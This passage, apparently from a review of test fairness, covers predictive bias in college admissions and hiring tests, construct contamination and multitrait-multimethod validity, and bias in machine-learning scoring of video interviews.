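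They regard these findings as false alarms, because one line would fit both groups if researchers knew everybody's error-free score. But colleges and employers have only scores that contain error, and for those scores the two groups' lines differ, which is why larger samples reveal the gap more often. A researcher who reports that a common line overpredicts the minority's performance is right about the predictions, but would be wrong to conclude that the test gives members of the minority higher scores than their ability warrants.

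A difference in slopes can also look like a difference in intercepts if a study includes only people with high scores. Suppose the two groups' lines cross at the average score and group A's is steeper by 0.1. An employer who hires only people at least one standard deviation above average will have data only where A's line is at least 0.1 higher. Aguinis and colleagues simulated samples of 1,000 people with a similar slope difference and no intercept difference in the full population. When only the top 40 per cent of scores remained, they found a significant intercept difference in up to 82 per cent of samples.

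#### Slopes

The main problem with testing for slope differences is that studies are too small. Several reviews of research on hiring tests had found typical samples of around 100 people. Even in simulations with an average sample size of 533 and conditions typical of cognitive ability tests, the regression test detected a slope difference in only 14 per cent of samples when the difference accounted for 1 per cent of the variance in performance, and in 39 per cent when it accounted for 4 per cent.

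Even a large study may fail to detect a difference in slopes. In 1999 Maria Rotundo and Paul Sackett compared 17,020 white workers with 1,212 Black workers who had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery and found no significant difference in slopes. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting one. That calculation is partly circular, because it assumes that the small difference Rotundo and Sackett observed is the true one. When Rotundo and Sackett compared the same white workers with 6,296 Black workers, the test's correlations with performance were 0.15 and 0.14, so if the slopes differ in that population, they probably do not differ much.

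The simulations therefore give good reason to distrust small studies that report equal slopes. They do not show that real slopes are unequal, because Aguinis and colleagues chose the differences in the simulated populations. The researchers suggested some reasons to expect real differences, including *stereotype threat*, in which people perform worse on a test because they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. But if stereotype threat lowered test scores but not later performance, a common line would underpredict the group's later performance, which is the opposite of the usual finding.

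### Nearly half a million students

In *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, Mattern and Patterson (2013) replied with real data on more than 475,000 students who entered American colleges between 2006 and 2008. Both worked for the College Board, which owns the SAT. Like older studies, theirs found that college grades were consistently overpredicted for Black students. They also published detailed tables for each college, which allowed critics to check their work.

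In *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016) reanalysed those tables and reproduced most of the figures. They predicted first-year grades from high-school grades and the three SAT section scores, then compared students with the same high-school grades and SAT scores.

| Comparison | Students | Average difference in college grades (scale of 0 to 4) |
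|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 29,734 and 304,372 | Black students 0.19 lower |
| Hispanic and white | 35,681 and 308,818 | Hispanic students 0.10 lower |
| Women and men | 257,336 and 220,433 | Women 0.15 higher |

The average differences in slopes were small for the two ethnic comparisons. SAT reading and mathematics scores were somewhat more strongly related to grades for women than for men.

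Whether 0.19 is a large difference depends on how one measures it. Adding race to the equation raised the average correlation between predicted and actual grades only from 0.473 to 0.479, so race explained about another 0.6 per cent of the variance in grades. But that share depends on the size of the group as well as the gap, and fewer than one in ten students in this comparison were Black. An error of a fifth of a grade point is modest for one student, because individual grades vary by much more than that, but it is noticeable for a whole group.

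Aguinis and colleagues focused mainly on how much the results varied between colleges. At one college, the lines relating SAT reading scores to grades were almost identical for Black and white students. At another, Hispanic students' grades were about 0.20 lower than white students' at every mathematics score. In many samples, the groups' predicted grades differed by at least 0.25 in one direction or the other, before any adjustment for chance.

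Some of that variation is noise. Mattern and Patterson included groups as small as 15 students. If grades scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.55 points, the average of 15 students has a standard error of about 0.14, so a gap of 0.25 could easily arise by chance. But differences between colleges remained after Aguinis and colleagues accounted for sample size, the narrower range of scores among admitted students, and several other features of the samples. Temp advised colleges in 1971 to study their own students, and this much larger set of data supports that advice.

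Dahlke and Sackett (2022), in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*, questioned whether underprediction of minority students was common. They combined the predictors into one composite, which is closer to how colleges use them, and measured the average distance between the groups' lines over the range of scores that minority students obtain. They concluded that predictive bias was small and generally took the form of overprediction.

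Aguinis and Culpepper objected that Dahlke and Sackett had described their measure as a complement to significance tests and then used it as the main criterion. Using the same college data, Aguinis and Culpepper compared three models: one line for everyone, lines with different intercepts, and lines with different intercepts and slopes. They judged each model by how well it should predict the grades of students whose data were not used to fit it, and found evidence of both intercept and slope differences.

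These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. With hundreds of thousands of students, a model that allows slopes to differ can predict slightly better even if the differences are too small to affect many admission decisions. Aguinis and Culpepper's method is suited to detecting a difference, and Dahlke and Sackett's to measuring its size.

### Job performance

Employers have no comparable data set, so researchers have combined many smaller studies. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, avoided the disputed significance test by calculating the distance between the lines directly. If scores and performance both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the minority's line is lower by

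d_Y − r × d_X

where d_Y is the gap in average performance, d_X is the gap in average scores, and r is the correlation between scores and performance. A positive result means that the majority's line overpredicts the minority. Berry and Zhao took pooled estimates of these three quantities from earlier research, corrected them for known distortions, and found that cognitive ability tests still typically overpredicted Black workers' job performance.

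For Hispanic workers, the direction of the bias is less certain. In 2020 Christopher Berry and other colleagues combined 305 samples, with 9,917 Hispanic and 74,428 white workers, and concluded that cognitive tests would often underpredict Hispanic applicants' performance. Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2021), in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection*, reached the opposite conclusion from 119 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, though they acknowledged that this depended on their assumptions about corrections.

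One of the differences was the score gap, which was 0.83 in the first analysis and 0.76 in the second. Suppose r is 0.30 and the true gap in performance is 0.24. With a score gap of 0.83, the formula gives −0.01, a slight underprediction. With a gap of 0.76, it gives 0.01, a slight overprediction. The lines are so close together that a small change in one estimate can reverse the result.

The disputed correction is for *range restriction*. People who already have a job have usually passed a selection process, so score gaps among them tend to be smaller than among applicants. Sackett, Zhang and Berry did not correct the gap, because most of their studies tested current employees and they saw no evidence that it had shrunk. Critics replied in 2023 that selection must have had some effect unless employers had hired at random. Sackett and other colleagues answered that researchers usually lack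 the applicant data needed for a correction. Settling the dispute would require better records of who applied.

### What causes overprediction?

When a test with measurement invariance predicts performance and the groups differ on the construct, random error in the predictors must account for some overprediction. The derivation gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose Black and white students differ by one standard deviation on a college's admission index, the index correlates 0.5 with grades within each group, and grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. Unreliability then produces a gap of 0.5 × 0.7 × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ, where ρ is the index's reliability. The gap is about 0.04 grade points if the reliability is 0.9 and about 0.09 if it is 0.8.

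Neither figure is close to the 0.19 in the college data. Reliability would have to be about 0.65 to explain the whole 0.19, but Mattern and Patterson reported 0.82 for high-school grades and about 0.9 for each SAT section. Borsboom and colleagues point out that reliability can be lower among applicants to one college than in the general population, because the applicants are more alike in ability. If this similarity halved the variance in scores but left the random error unchanged, a reliability of 0.9 would fall to 0.8. More than half of the gap would still be unexplained, and the groups at a single college may also differ by less than one standard deviation.

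Unreliability also does not explain the results for women. Women averaged lower than men on SAT mathematics in those years, so random error alone should have made that section overpredict their grades. Instead, SAT scores underpredict women's grades.

A second explanation is that the equation leaves out something that affects grades and differs between groups. The correlations that Aguinis and colleagues reproduced partly test this, because they show how much group membership adds to different sets of predictors. The table gives approximate percentages of the variance in college grades, calculated from the average correlations.

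| Predictors already in the equation | Added by Black or white | Added by Hispanic or white | Added by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT only | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| High-school grades only | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Both | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Adding high-school grades to SAT scores halves sex's contribution to predicting college grades, presumably because high-school grades reflect study habits that the SAT does not measure. For Black and Hispanic students, the larger change comes from adding SAT scores to high-school grades. Colleges that dropped the SAT and relied on high-school grades alone would therefore probably overpredict these students' college grades by more than before.

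One possible reason is that the same high-school grade represents different preparation at different schools. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, point out that most studies don't separate the characteristics of students from those of their schools. Suppose most students at one high school are Black, and all its students, whatever their race, earn college grades 0.2 lower than predicted. In a regression that includes race but not school, part of that shortfall will appear as an effect of race. Mbekeani and Koretz examined data on 2011 graduates of New York City's public high schools and suggest that differences between schools may explain part of the overprediction.

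If they are right, the cause is partly unequal schooling rather than how the SAT treats Black students. Predictions from test scores and grades alone would still be too high. A college could correct them by adding the high school to its equation, but that would lower the predictions for every applicant from a weak school, including those who had done well despite it.

The third explanation is a flawed criterion, such as the unfair marking that pulled down group B's line at the invented college. Errors that raise a group's grades can hide overprediction, for example if its students take easier courses. Aguinis and colleagues list differences in course difficulty, lenient ratings, and mentoring programmes among the possible reasons results vary between colleges. To tell these influences apart from an omitted predictor, a college would need evidence beyond the regression lines, such as whether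 the gap shrinks when lecturers mark exams without knowing whose they are.

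## 1959–2021: How contaminated scores and overlapping constructs disadvantage groups

Regression lines, selection ratios and DIF statistics all assume that some scores or grades measure what they are supposed to, which critics of testing doubt. Before Cleary published her definition, personality psychologists had found a way to examine this assumption by comparing measures of several constructs to see whether each score reflects the construct it is named after or partly something else.

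### Telling the construct from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every score reflects both a construct (they wrote "trait") and a method of measuring it. An interviewer's rating of an applicant's conscientiousness, for example, depends partly on how conscientious the applicant is and partly on things that would affect any rating by that interviewer, such as a good first impression. Variation that comes from the method is called *method variance*, and it is contamination if it has nothing to do with the construct.

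In 1920 Edward Thorndike, Robert's father, had noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He blamed the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of somebody colours judgements of separate qualities. But he could only argue that the correlation was higher than common sense allowed, and perhaps clever teachers do speak well. To separate a halo effect from a real relationship, researchers need to measure at least two constructs with at least two methods. They set out all the correlations in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

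Suppose an employer wants to know how conscientious (careful and dependable) and how extraverted (outgoing and talkative) its applicants are. Interviewers rate both qualities, and former colleagues rate both on a questionnaire. The correlations might look like this, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

| | Interview: conscientiousness | Interview: extraversion | Colleagues: conscientiousness | Colleagues: extraversion |
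|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: conscientiousness | (0.80) | | | |
| Interview: extraversion | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Colleagues: conscientiousness | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Colleagues: extraversion | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Measures of the same construct by different methods should correlate substantially. Here they correlate 0.40 and 0.50.
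2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different constructs measured by different methods, here 0.30 and 0.10.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. The interview fails this requirement, because its two ratings correlate 0.60.
4. The same constructs should go together whichever method researchers use. This takes at least three constructs to check.

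Only the first requirement concerns convergent validity. The other three concern discriminant validity.

Researchers often summarise a large matrix with a few averages. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, use four indices from a 2012 article by Woehr and colleagues:

| Index | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence (C1) | Average correlation for the same construct and different methods | 0.45 |
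| Discrimination (D1) | C1 minus the average for different constructs and different methods | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Discrimination (D2) | C1 minus the average for different constructs and the same method | 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 |
| Method variance (MV) | Average for different constructs and the same method, minus the average for different constructs and different methods | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |

Researchers ignore the minus signs of correlations in the averages they subtract, since a strong negative correlation between two constructs also means that the measures overlap. Good measures have a high C1, positive D1 and D2, and little method variance.

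The averages in the example look tolerable because they combine a good method with a bad one. If the employer uses only the interview's own correlation of 0.60 in the last two rows, D2 falls to −0.15 and method variance rises to 0.40. Interviewers also seem to mistake talkativeness for conscientiousness more than the reverse. Their ratings of conscientiousness correlate 0.30 with colleagues' ratings of extraversion, while their ratings of extraversion correlate only 0.10 with colleagues' ratings of conscientiousness.

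In the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected from published research, variance from the measurement method usually exceeded variance from the constructs. In a 1934 study, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with each other, but no more than 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. Robert Thorndike reported on a test of "social intelligence" in 1936. In Campbell and Fiske's arrangement of the data, the parts of this test correlated 0.28 with each other on average, and 0.33 with parts of an ordinary mental test that used different methods. In a 1956 study, people's ratings of their peers' intelligence correlated 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence, but also 0.46 with an objective measure of effort.

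Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the matrix uses observed correlations, which include measurement error, and provides no test of whether one correlation is significantly higher than another. A short, unreliable questionnaire may therefore seem to lack convergent validity even if it measures the right construct. Statistical models can separate construct, method and error, but they often fail to reach a usable solution, even with simulated data designed to fit them. Marsh and colleagues instead use several questions for each construct, estimate the correlations without measurement error, and check whether those correlations meet Campbell and Fiske's requirements. They demonstrated this method on data from 18,047 students, far more than most employers could assess.

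### From contamination to unequal hiring

To see how a contaminated score affects a group, let T be conscientiousness and C extraversion. Suppose they are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The interviewers' score for conscientiousness is

score = T + 0.5C

Groups A and B are equally conscientious on average, but A's average extraversion is 0.6 higher. The effect on hiring follows in four steps:

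1. Extraversion raises A's average score by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 relative to B's.
2. The variance of the scores within each group is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.12.
3. Cohen's d is 0.3 ÷ 1.12, or about 0.27.
4. If 20 per cent of A pass, the cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations above A's average and 1.11 above B's, and about 13 per cent of B pass.

The adverse impact ratio is about 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, although the groups do not differ in conscientiousness, the quality the employer wanted. This is measurement bias, because an applicant from B scores 0.3 lower on average than an equally conscientious applicant from A.

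The employer could easily overlook the contamination. The score correlates 0.89 with true conscientiousness, which most psychologists would consider excellent, and a DIF analysis would not detect the problem if extraversion helped equally on every interview question. The score's correlation of 0.45 with extraversion is the warning sign, because extraversion and conscientiousness are unrelated.

Employers often rate several qualities and add up the scores, which can widen the gap. Suppose the interviewers also rate other qualities, such as honesty and patience, that are unrelated to each other and to extraversion. Suppose too that the groups are equal on all of these qualities and that talkativeness adds 0.5C to every rating.

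| Ratings in the total | Gap between A and B (d) | Share of B that passes if 20% of A pass | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 11% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 10% | 0.49 |

Few people are outstanding in every quality, so an applicant's real strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out in the total, but the advantage from being talkative is the same in every rating and adds up. Yet any two of these ratings correlate only 0.20, which few employers would find alarming.

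Weak discriminant validity is still only a reason to investigate. If A and B were equally extraverted, the contamination would not bias the scores against either group. Extraversion may also matter for the job. A salesperson has to talk to strangers, so an employer hiring for sales could defend giving credit for extraversion, but not labeling it conscientiousness.

A multitrait-multimethod matrix does not identify every contaminant. If interviewers marked down applicants with foreign accents, the matrix might show high method variance but not the reason for it.

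### Messick and the *Standards*

Psychologists had traditionally divided validity into three types (content, criterion and construct), and the 1978 federal guidelines let employers choose which type to study. An employer could therefore show that scores predicted supervisors' ratings without asking what either measured. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called the three-way division "fragmented and incomplete". He had argued since the early 1980s that every use of a test depends on construct validity.

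Messick (1981), in *Evidence and Ethics in the Evaluation of Tests*, distinguished between interpreting a score and using it, and wanted testers to examine both the evidence for each and the consequences of each. He developed the resulting four questions at length in a 1989 chapter. Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity*, describes that chapter as the culmination of a decade of rapid change in validity theory.

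| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Does it measure the construct? | Is the construct relevant to this purpose, and is the score useful here? |
| Consequences | What value judgements does the interpretation imply? | What are the effects on people and society? |

For the contaminated interview, the answer to the first question is "only partly", and this makes the other answers worse. The employer implies that quiet applicants are careless by calling the score "conscientiousness". Hiring on that score means turning away capable people, more of them from B than from A.

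A bad consequence does not by itself make a score invalid, since an accurate score could produce the same ratio of 0.67 if the groups really differed. The employer has to find the cause of the ratio. If the cause is contamination or deficiency, the ratio counts against the score's validity.

The 2014 *Standards* apply this reasoning to fairness. Their fairness chapter combines three chapters of the 1999 edition and changed more than any other, according to Buros' summary of it, *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The older chapters dealt separately with fairness in general, test-takers' language backgrounds, and disabilities. Once fairness is part of validity, these become versions of one problem, in which something other than the construct affects some people's scores more than others'.

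No new edition has replaced the 2014 text. AERA and NCME invited comments on the revision at three joint sessions in 2026, one of which covered major changes proposed for the chapters on developing, administering and scoring tests. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that members who answered an earlier survey wanted the new edition to cover machine learning and automation, and to address fairness throughout.

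### When the criterion has the same fault

Supervisors can be as impressed by talkative people as interviewers are. Suppose the employer checks its interview against supervisors' ratings of the people it hired:

rating = T + kC + u

Here k is how much the supervisors reward extraversion, and u, with a variance of 3, is everything else that affects the ratings. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the people hired vary as much as the applicants did. The interview score is always T + 0.5C, so it understates B's conscientiousness by 0.3 relative to A's.

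| Supervisors' reward for extraversion (k) | B's regression line compared with A's | Correlation of score and rating | Verdict by Cleary's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 higher | 0.45 | Biased against B |
| 0.5 | Identical | 0.54 | Unbiased |
| 1 | 0.24 lower | 0.60 | Biased in favour of B |

Cleary's method detects the interview's bias against group B if the supervisors rate fairly. If the supervisors share the interviewers' preference, the method finds no bias, and if their preference is stronger, the interview appears to favour B. The correlation between interview scores and ratings also rises as the ratings become more biased, because the two share more contamination.

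An employer in the second situation might even reject a better test. A perfect measure of conscientiousness would correlate only 0.49 with these ratings, compared with 0.54 for the contaminated interview. It would also fail Cleary's check and seem to overpredict B's performance. B's line would be 0.3 below A's, because the supervisors underrate B's employees while the test measures them accurately. Given these results, the employer would probably keep the interview.

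This example shows that regression lines are little evidence that a test is fair when the criterion is someone's opinion. It does not prove that biased ratings or grades cause the usual overprediction for Black workers and students, which has other possible explanations.

Booth and colleagues recommend training raters in a common standard, using a diverse panel, and monitoring how well its members agree. Agreement alone is weak evidence that ratings are valid, because raters who all prefer talkative people will also agree. The employer can learn more by applying Campbell and Fiske's approach to the criterion. If supervisors' ratings of accuracy correlate more with how talkative employees are than with the number of mistakes in their work, the ratings are flawed.

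The problem also arises with *ground truth*, the human ratings or questionnaire scores that a machine-learning model learns to reproduce. Booth and colleagues warn that if human bias contaminates these ratings, the model's scores will very likely contain it too.

### Jacobs and Wallach bring the critique to computer science

Computer scientists usually judge a model by how well it predicts outcomes for people whose data they did not use to build it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued in *Measurement and Fairness*, which they presented at a conference in 2021, that this way of judging models leaves out the step where many harms begin. In that step, developers choose something they can record to stand for something they cannot observe, then treat the two as the same.

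Their clearest example concerns American programmes that give extra care to patients with complex health problems. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models that select patients predict the cost of their future care. Cost depends on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had therefore cost far less than white patients with comparable needs. When Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model, they found that only 18 per cent of the patients it identified for extra care were Black, and that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs.

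In the terms used above, need is T and access to care is C. Even a model that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would pass over some Black patients who were as ill as the white patients it selected. It would still satisfy Cleary's definition, because its errors in predicting costs would be zero in both groups. To fix this, the developers would have to predict a better measure of health, since more data or a better algorithm would only improve the prediction of costs.

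COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica examined in 2016, has a similar fault. Its developers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes lead to no arrest, so the outcome depends on policing as well as on defendants' behaviour. ProPublica and the company disagreed about which rates should be equal across races, but neither could include unrecorded crimes in the calculations. Jacobs and Wallach regard the disagreement as one about values, much as Hunter and Schmidt in 1976 had regarded the debate on fair selection.

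Developers could compare COMPAS with other risk scores, but scores based on arrests would probably agree with it for the wrong reason. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create "a false sense of security". They therefore ask for several kinds of evidence. For example, scores should be stable when the construct has not changed, and should predict relevant outcomes not used to build the model.

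Some models used to rate American teachers by their pupils' test results don't even produce stable scores. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. One widely used model also gave consistently lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor and non-white pupils. Jacobs and Wallach think social inequality is a far more likely explanation than better teachers avoiding such schools. They may be right, but unequal averages can't establish the cause, for teachers or for test-takers. Researchers would need to know how the same teachers score after changing schools.

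### Overlap that is real, and prediction without explanation

A high correlation between two scores may be correct, because the constructs they measure may be correlated. If conscientiousness and extraversion correlated 0.45, a perfect measure of conscientiousness would correlate with extraversion as highly as the contaminated interview does. Jacobs and Wallach therefore ask only that two measures correlate no more than their constructs do. They add that in the United States, a measure of social and economic status unrelated to race would be suspect.

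Comparing methods can help distinguish real overlap from contamination. In the invented matrix, conscientiousness and extraversion correlate 0.60 in the interviewers' ratings but only 0.20 in the colleagues' ratings, so the interviewers are probably exaggerating the overlap.

Sometimes two test methods share a fault. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that measured each with both verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon estimated that 61 per cent of the systematic variance was common to all four sets of scores, while only about 11 per cent was specific to mechanical or electrical knowledge. The common part could be real competence that people had gained in industrial jobs, or it could be skill at multiple-choice tests, which both types of question required. Campbell and Fiske thought nobody could interpret the common part without trying more varied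 methods and less closely related constructs.

If the interview score is T + 0.5C, the employer can measure extraversion separately and subtract half of it from everyone's score, which removes the gap without treating the groups differently. But if the employer is wrong and the score measures only conscientiousness, the same subtraction creates a new bias by lowering A's average by 0.3 relative to B's.

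Marsh and colleagues argue that what researchers call method variance may be worth measuring. A pupil's confidence in mathematics differs from their confidence in biology, for instance, and that difference is not an error. Campbell and Fiske had already noted that the distinction between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose. A habit of agreeing with every statement spoils most questionnaires, but it is what a psychologist studying acquiescence wants to measure.

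Some employers might reply that they do not need to know what a score measures as long as it predicts performance. This is reasonable when the criterion is sound. With fair supervisors, the regression lines were enough to show that the interview underpredicted B's performance, without a theory of personality. An employer may also gain from a score that mixes several useful qualities, even if psychologists cannot name them all.

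But an employer who doesn't know why a score predicts performance cannot tell where the prediction will fail. The contaminated interview might select good salespeople because customers like talkative staff. An employer who believed the interview measured conscientiousness and used it to hire proofreaders would turn away careful, quiet applicants and gain nothing. Prediction alone is most convincing when the employer can record the result directly, for example by counting the errors a proofreader misses, rather than rely on a supervisor's impression.

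## 2018–2025: Trained models that score video interviews

In an *automated video interview*, applicants record answers to a fixed list of questions with no interviewer present, and software scores the recordings. Interviewers who mistake talkativeness for conscientiousness may misjudge a few dozen applicants, but a model fitted to their ratings can repeat the mistake with everyone who applies. According to Hickman and colleagues, one vendor had conducted more than a million such interviews by mid-2019, although psychologists had published little evidence on whether the scores were reliable or valid.

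### From a recording to a score

Booth and colleagues built a typical system from mock job interviews with 511 college students. The work has five steps:

1. Each student records answers of one to three minutes to six questions, such as how they approached a difficult situation at work.
2. At least three trained people watch the answers and rate the student on hireability, intelligence and the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. The average ratings become the ground truth, which the model has to reproduce.
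3. Software transcribes the speech and turns each interview into nearly 7,900 numbers, or *features*. About 7,500 describe words and phrases, 125 describe the voice, and 250 describe the face and body movements.
4. An algorithm searches for a rule that converts the features into the ratings. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, as in ordinary regression. Booth and colleagues used a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
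5. The researchers test the rule on people whose data they did not use to fit it. Booth and colleagues split the students into five parts, fitted the model to four and predicted the ratings in the fifth, and repeated this until every student had a prediction.

The last step is essential because there were 15 times as many features as students. With that many features, an algorithm can always find a combination that matches the ratings by chance.

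### Bias relative to the ratings

Tay and colleagues define *machine-learning measurement bias* as a difference between groups in how a trained model functions. The model may predict different scores for people from different groups who have the same ground truth, or its predictions may be less accurate for one group than for another.

The first form closely resembles ordinary measurement bias, with the ground truth Y in place of the construct θ. A model is free of it if people with the same Y have the same expected predicted score, E(Ŷ | Y, g), whatever their group g. Researchers can check this directly because Y, unlike θ, is recorded.

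Tay and colleagues describe several checks for bias. Researchers can compare predictions for men and women with the same ratings, or compare the gap between men's and women's average predictions with the gap between their average ratings. They can also fit a separate regression line for each group, as Cleary did. Comparing averages alone can miss a bias that favours one group's high scorers and the other group's low scorers.

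Unequal accuracy is harder to interpret, because a correlation depends on how much the people in a group differ from one another. Suppose that predictions follow the same line in both groups, rising by 0.5 for each additional point in the ratings, with equal scatter around it. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B, a correlation of 0.50 in A corresponds to one of 0.28 in B. The model appears much less accurate for B, even though people with the same rating get the same distribution of predictions in both groups.

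The larger weakness is that all these checks rely on the ratings being correct. The interviewers in the earlier example gave a score of T + 0.5C, where T is conscientiousness and C is extraversion, and group A averaged 0.6 higher than group B on extraversion. A model that reproduced their ratings perfectly would have no machine-learning measurement bias, but it would still score applicants from group B 0.3 points lower, on average, than equally conscientious applicants from group A.

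A better model, one that somehow measured conscientiousness alone, would fail the check. Among people with the same interview rating, it would score members of B 0.24 higher than members of A. It would therefore count as biased in favour of B under this definition, even though it had corrected the interviewers' error.

Tay and colleagues acknowledge that ground truth can be wrong, and recommend testing questionnaires for bias before using them to train a model. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019) describes another approach, annotating interviews for possible sources of human bias and using the annotations, alone and with data from the video, to predict the performance ratings. If the annotations improve the predictions of a model that already accounts for what applicants said, the raters were probably reacting to something other than their answers.

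### Where bias can enter

Flawed ratings are only one possible source of bias. Tay and colleagues trace the process from the person being assessed to the model's prediction and find that differences between groups can arise at each stage.

| Stage | What can differ between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | How accurately the ground truth reflects the construct | Raters favour one sex |
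| Setting | Which side of people's personality the setting brings out | Younger adults may have a less settled personality at work than older ones |
| Behaviour | How people with the same trait behave | Women smile and nod more than men in interviews |
| Features | How accurately software records the behaviour | A slow internet connection makes the video lag |
| Fitting | Which features the model uses, and how it weights or rescales them | Researchers standardise men's and women's features separately |

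Errors can also build up when one model supplies data to another. Speech recognition is less accurate for dialects than for the majority's standard speech. If a second program then judges how positive the transcript sounds, and a third uses that judgement to estimate personality, each may add its own errors to those it received.

When Hickman and other colleagues later tested speech recognition in interviews, it was less accurate for some groups than for others, but this did not meaningfully bias the interview scores. One reason may be that people say enough in an interview that a few more wrong words need not change a score much. Students in the interviews that Hickman and colleagues studied spoke about 900 words on average. A biased component is therefore a reason to check the final scores, but it is not enough to show that they are biased.

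### Larger gaps in predictions than in ratings

Of the 511 students in Booth and colleagues' study, 62 per cent were women and 37 per cent were men. The researchers left gender out of the features and compared the gap between men and women in the raters' scores with the gap in the model's predictions. Accuracy here is the rank correlation between the raters' scores and the model's predictions.

| Quality | Group with the higher average | Accuracy | Gap in ratings (d) | Gap in predictions (d) |
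|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Women | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Extraversion | Women | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Intelligence | Women | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Hireability | Women | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | Women | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Emotional stability | Men | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Every gap grew and kept its direction. The seventh quality, agreeableness, is not in the table because the model could hardly predict it, with an accuracy of 0.03.

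Women had the advantage in most of these predictions, but they don't in all automated interviews. Booth and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Skanda Muralidhar and colleagues, in which a model often rated men substantially higher than women on professional and social skills. Muralidhar's team suspected that the human raters had relied on gender stereotypes.

To see what the larger gaps might mean for hiring, Booth and colleagues selected the top 10 per cent on hireability. Using the human ratings, they selected 10 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men, an adverse impact ratio of 1.0. Using the predictions, they selected 11 per cent of the women and 8 per cent of the men, a ratio of 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

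Only about 51 people were selected, so the difference between a ratio of 1.0 (roughly 32 women and 19 men) and 0.70 (roughly 36 women and 15 men) comes from about four places. The results for openness show how unstable such ratios are. The gap in predicted openness (0.39) was almost the same as the gap in predicted hireability (0.37), and if the scores were normally distributed, both would produce a ratio of about 0.5. The actual ratios were 0.32 for openness and 0.70 for hireability. The gaps in average scores are better evidence because they use data from everyone.

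### How imperfect prediction widens a gap

Booth and colleagues argue that a model which no longer changes after training cannot itself be a source of bias, so any bias must come from an earlier step. But the standardised gap can grow simply because the model predicts imperfectly:

1. A model that cannot distinguish people well gives most of them predictions close to the average. For least-squares predictions, the standard deviation of the predictions is r times that of the ratings, where r is the model's accuracy.
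2. Suppose the model preserves the difference between men's and women's average ratings exactly.
3. Cohen's d divides that difference by the standard deviation, which is now smaller. The gap in predictions is therefore the gap in ratings divided by r.

For openness this gives 0.13 ÷ 0.34 = 0.38, almost exactly the 0.39 that Booth and colleagues found. They also noticed that the predictions had a narrower spread than the ratings, running from about 3 to 6 rather than from 1 to 7.

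The formula is Darlington's first criterion of 1971, with ratings as the outcome, so the openness model probably satisfies Cleary's definition. Men and women with the same predicted score have about the same average rating. But the model fails Tay and colleagues' first check, because among men and women with the same *rating*, women's predicted scores are about 0.35 standard deviations higher. Whether the openness scores are biased depends on which comparison one makes, as it did for imperfect tests in the 1970s.

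For extraversion, the same calculation gives 0.09 ÷ 0.47 = 0.19, far below the observed 0.49. In units of the original ratings, the average difference between women and men grew from 0.09 to about 0.23 standard deviations. A model might increase the difference if it relied on something correlated with both extraversion and gender. Smiling is a plausible candidate, because women smile more in interviews and Hickman and colleagues found that variation in smiling raised predicted extraversion in their own models. But the increase of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.08 in a sample of this size, so it could be due to chance.

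Conscientiousness and emotional stability differ in the other direction, with observed gaps of 0.61 and 0.66 where dividing by r would give more than 1.0. The predicted ratings kept only about 60 per cent of the original difference between men and women on these traits, yet Cohen's d nearly doubled because the spread of the ratings shrank even more. Judged by d alone, the model exaggerated the difference in conscientiousness, but a manager reading the predicted ratings would see a smaller difference than the raters reported.

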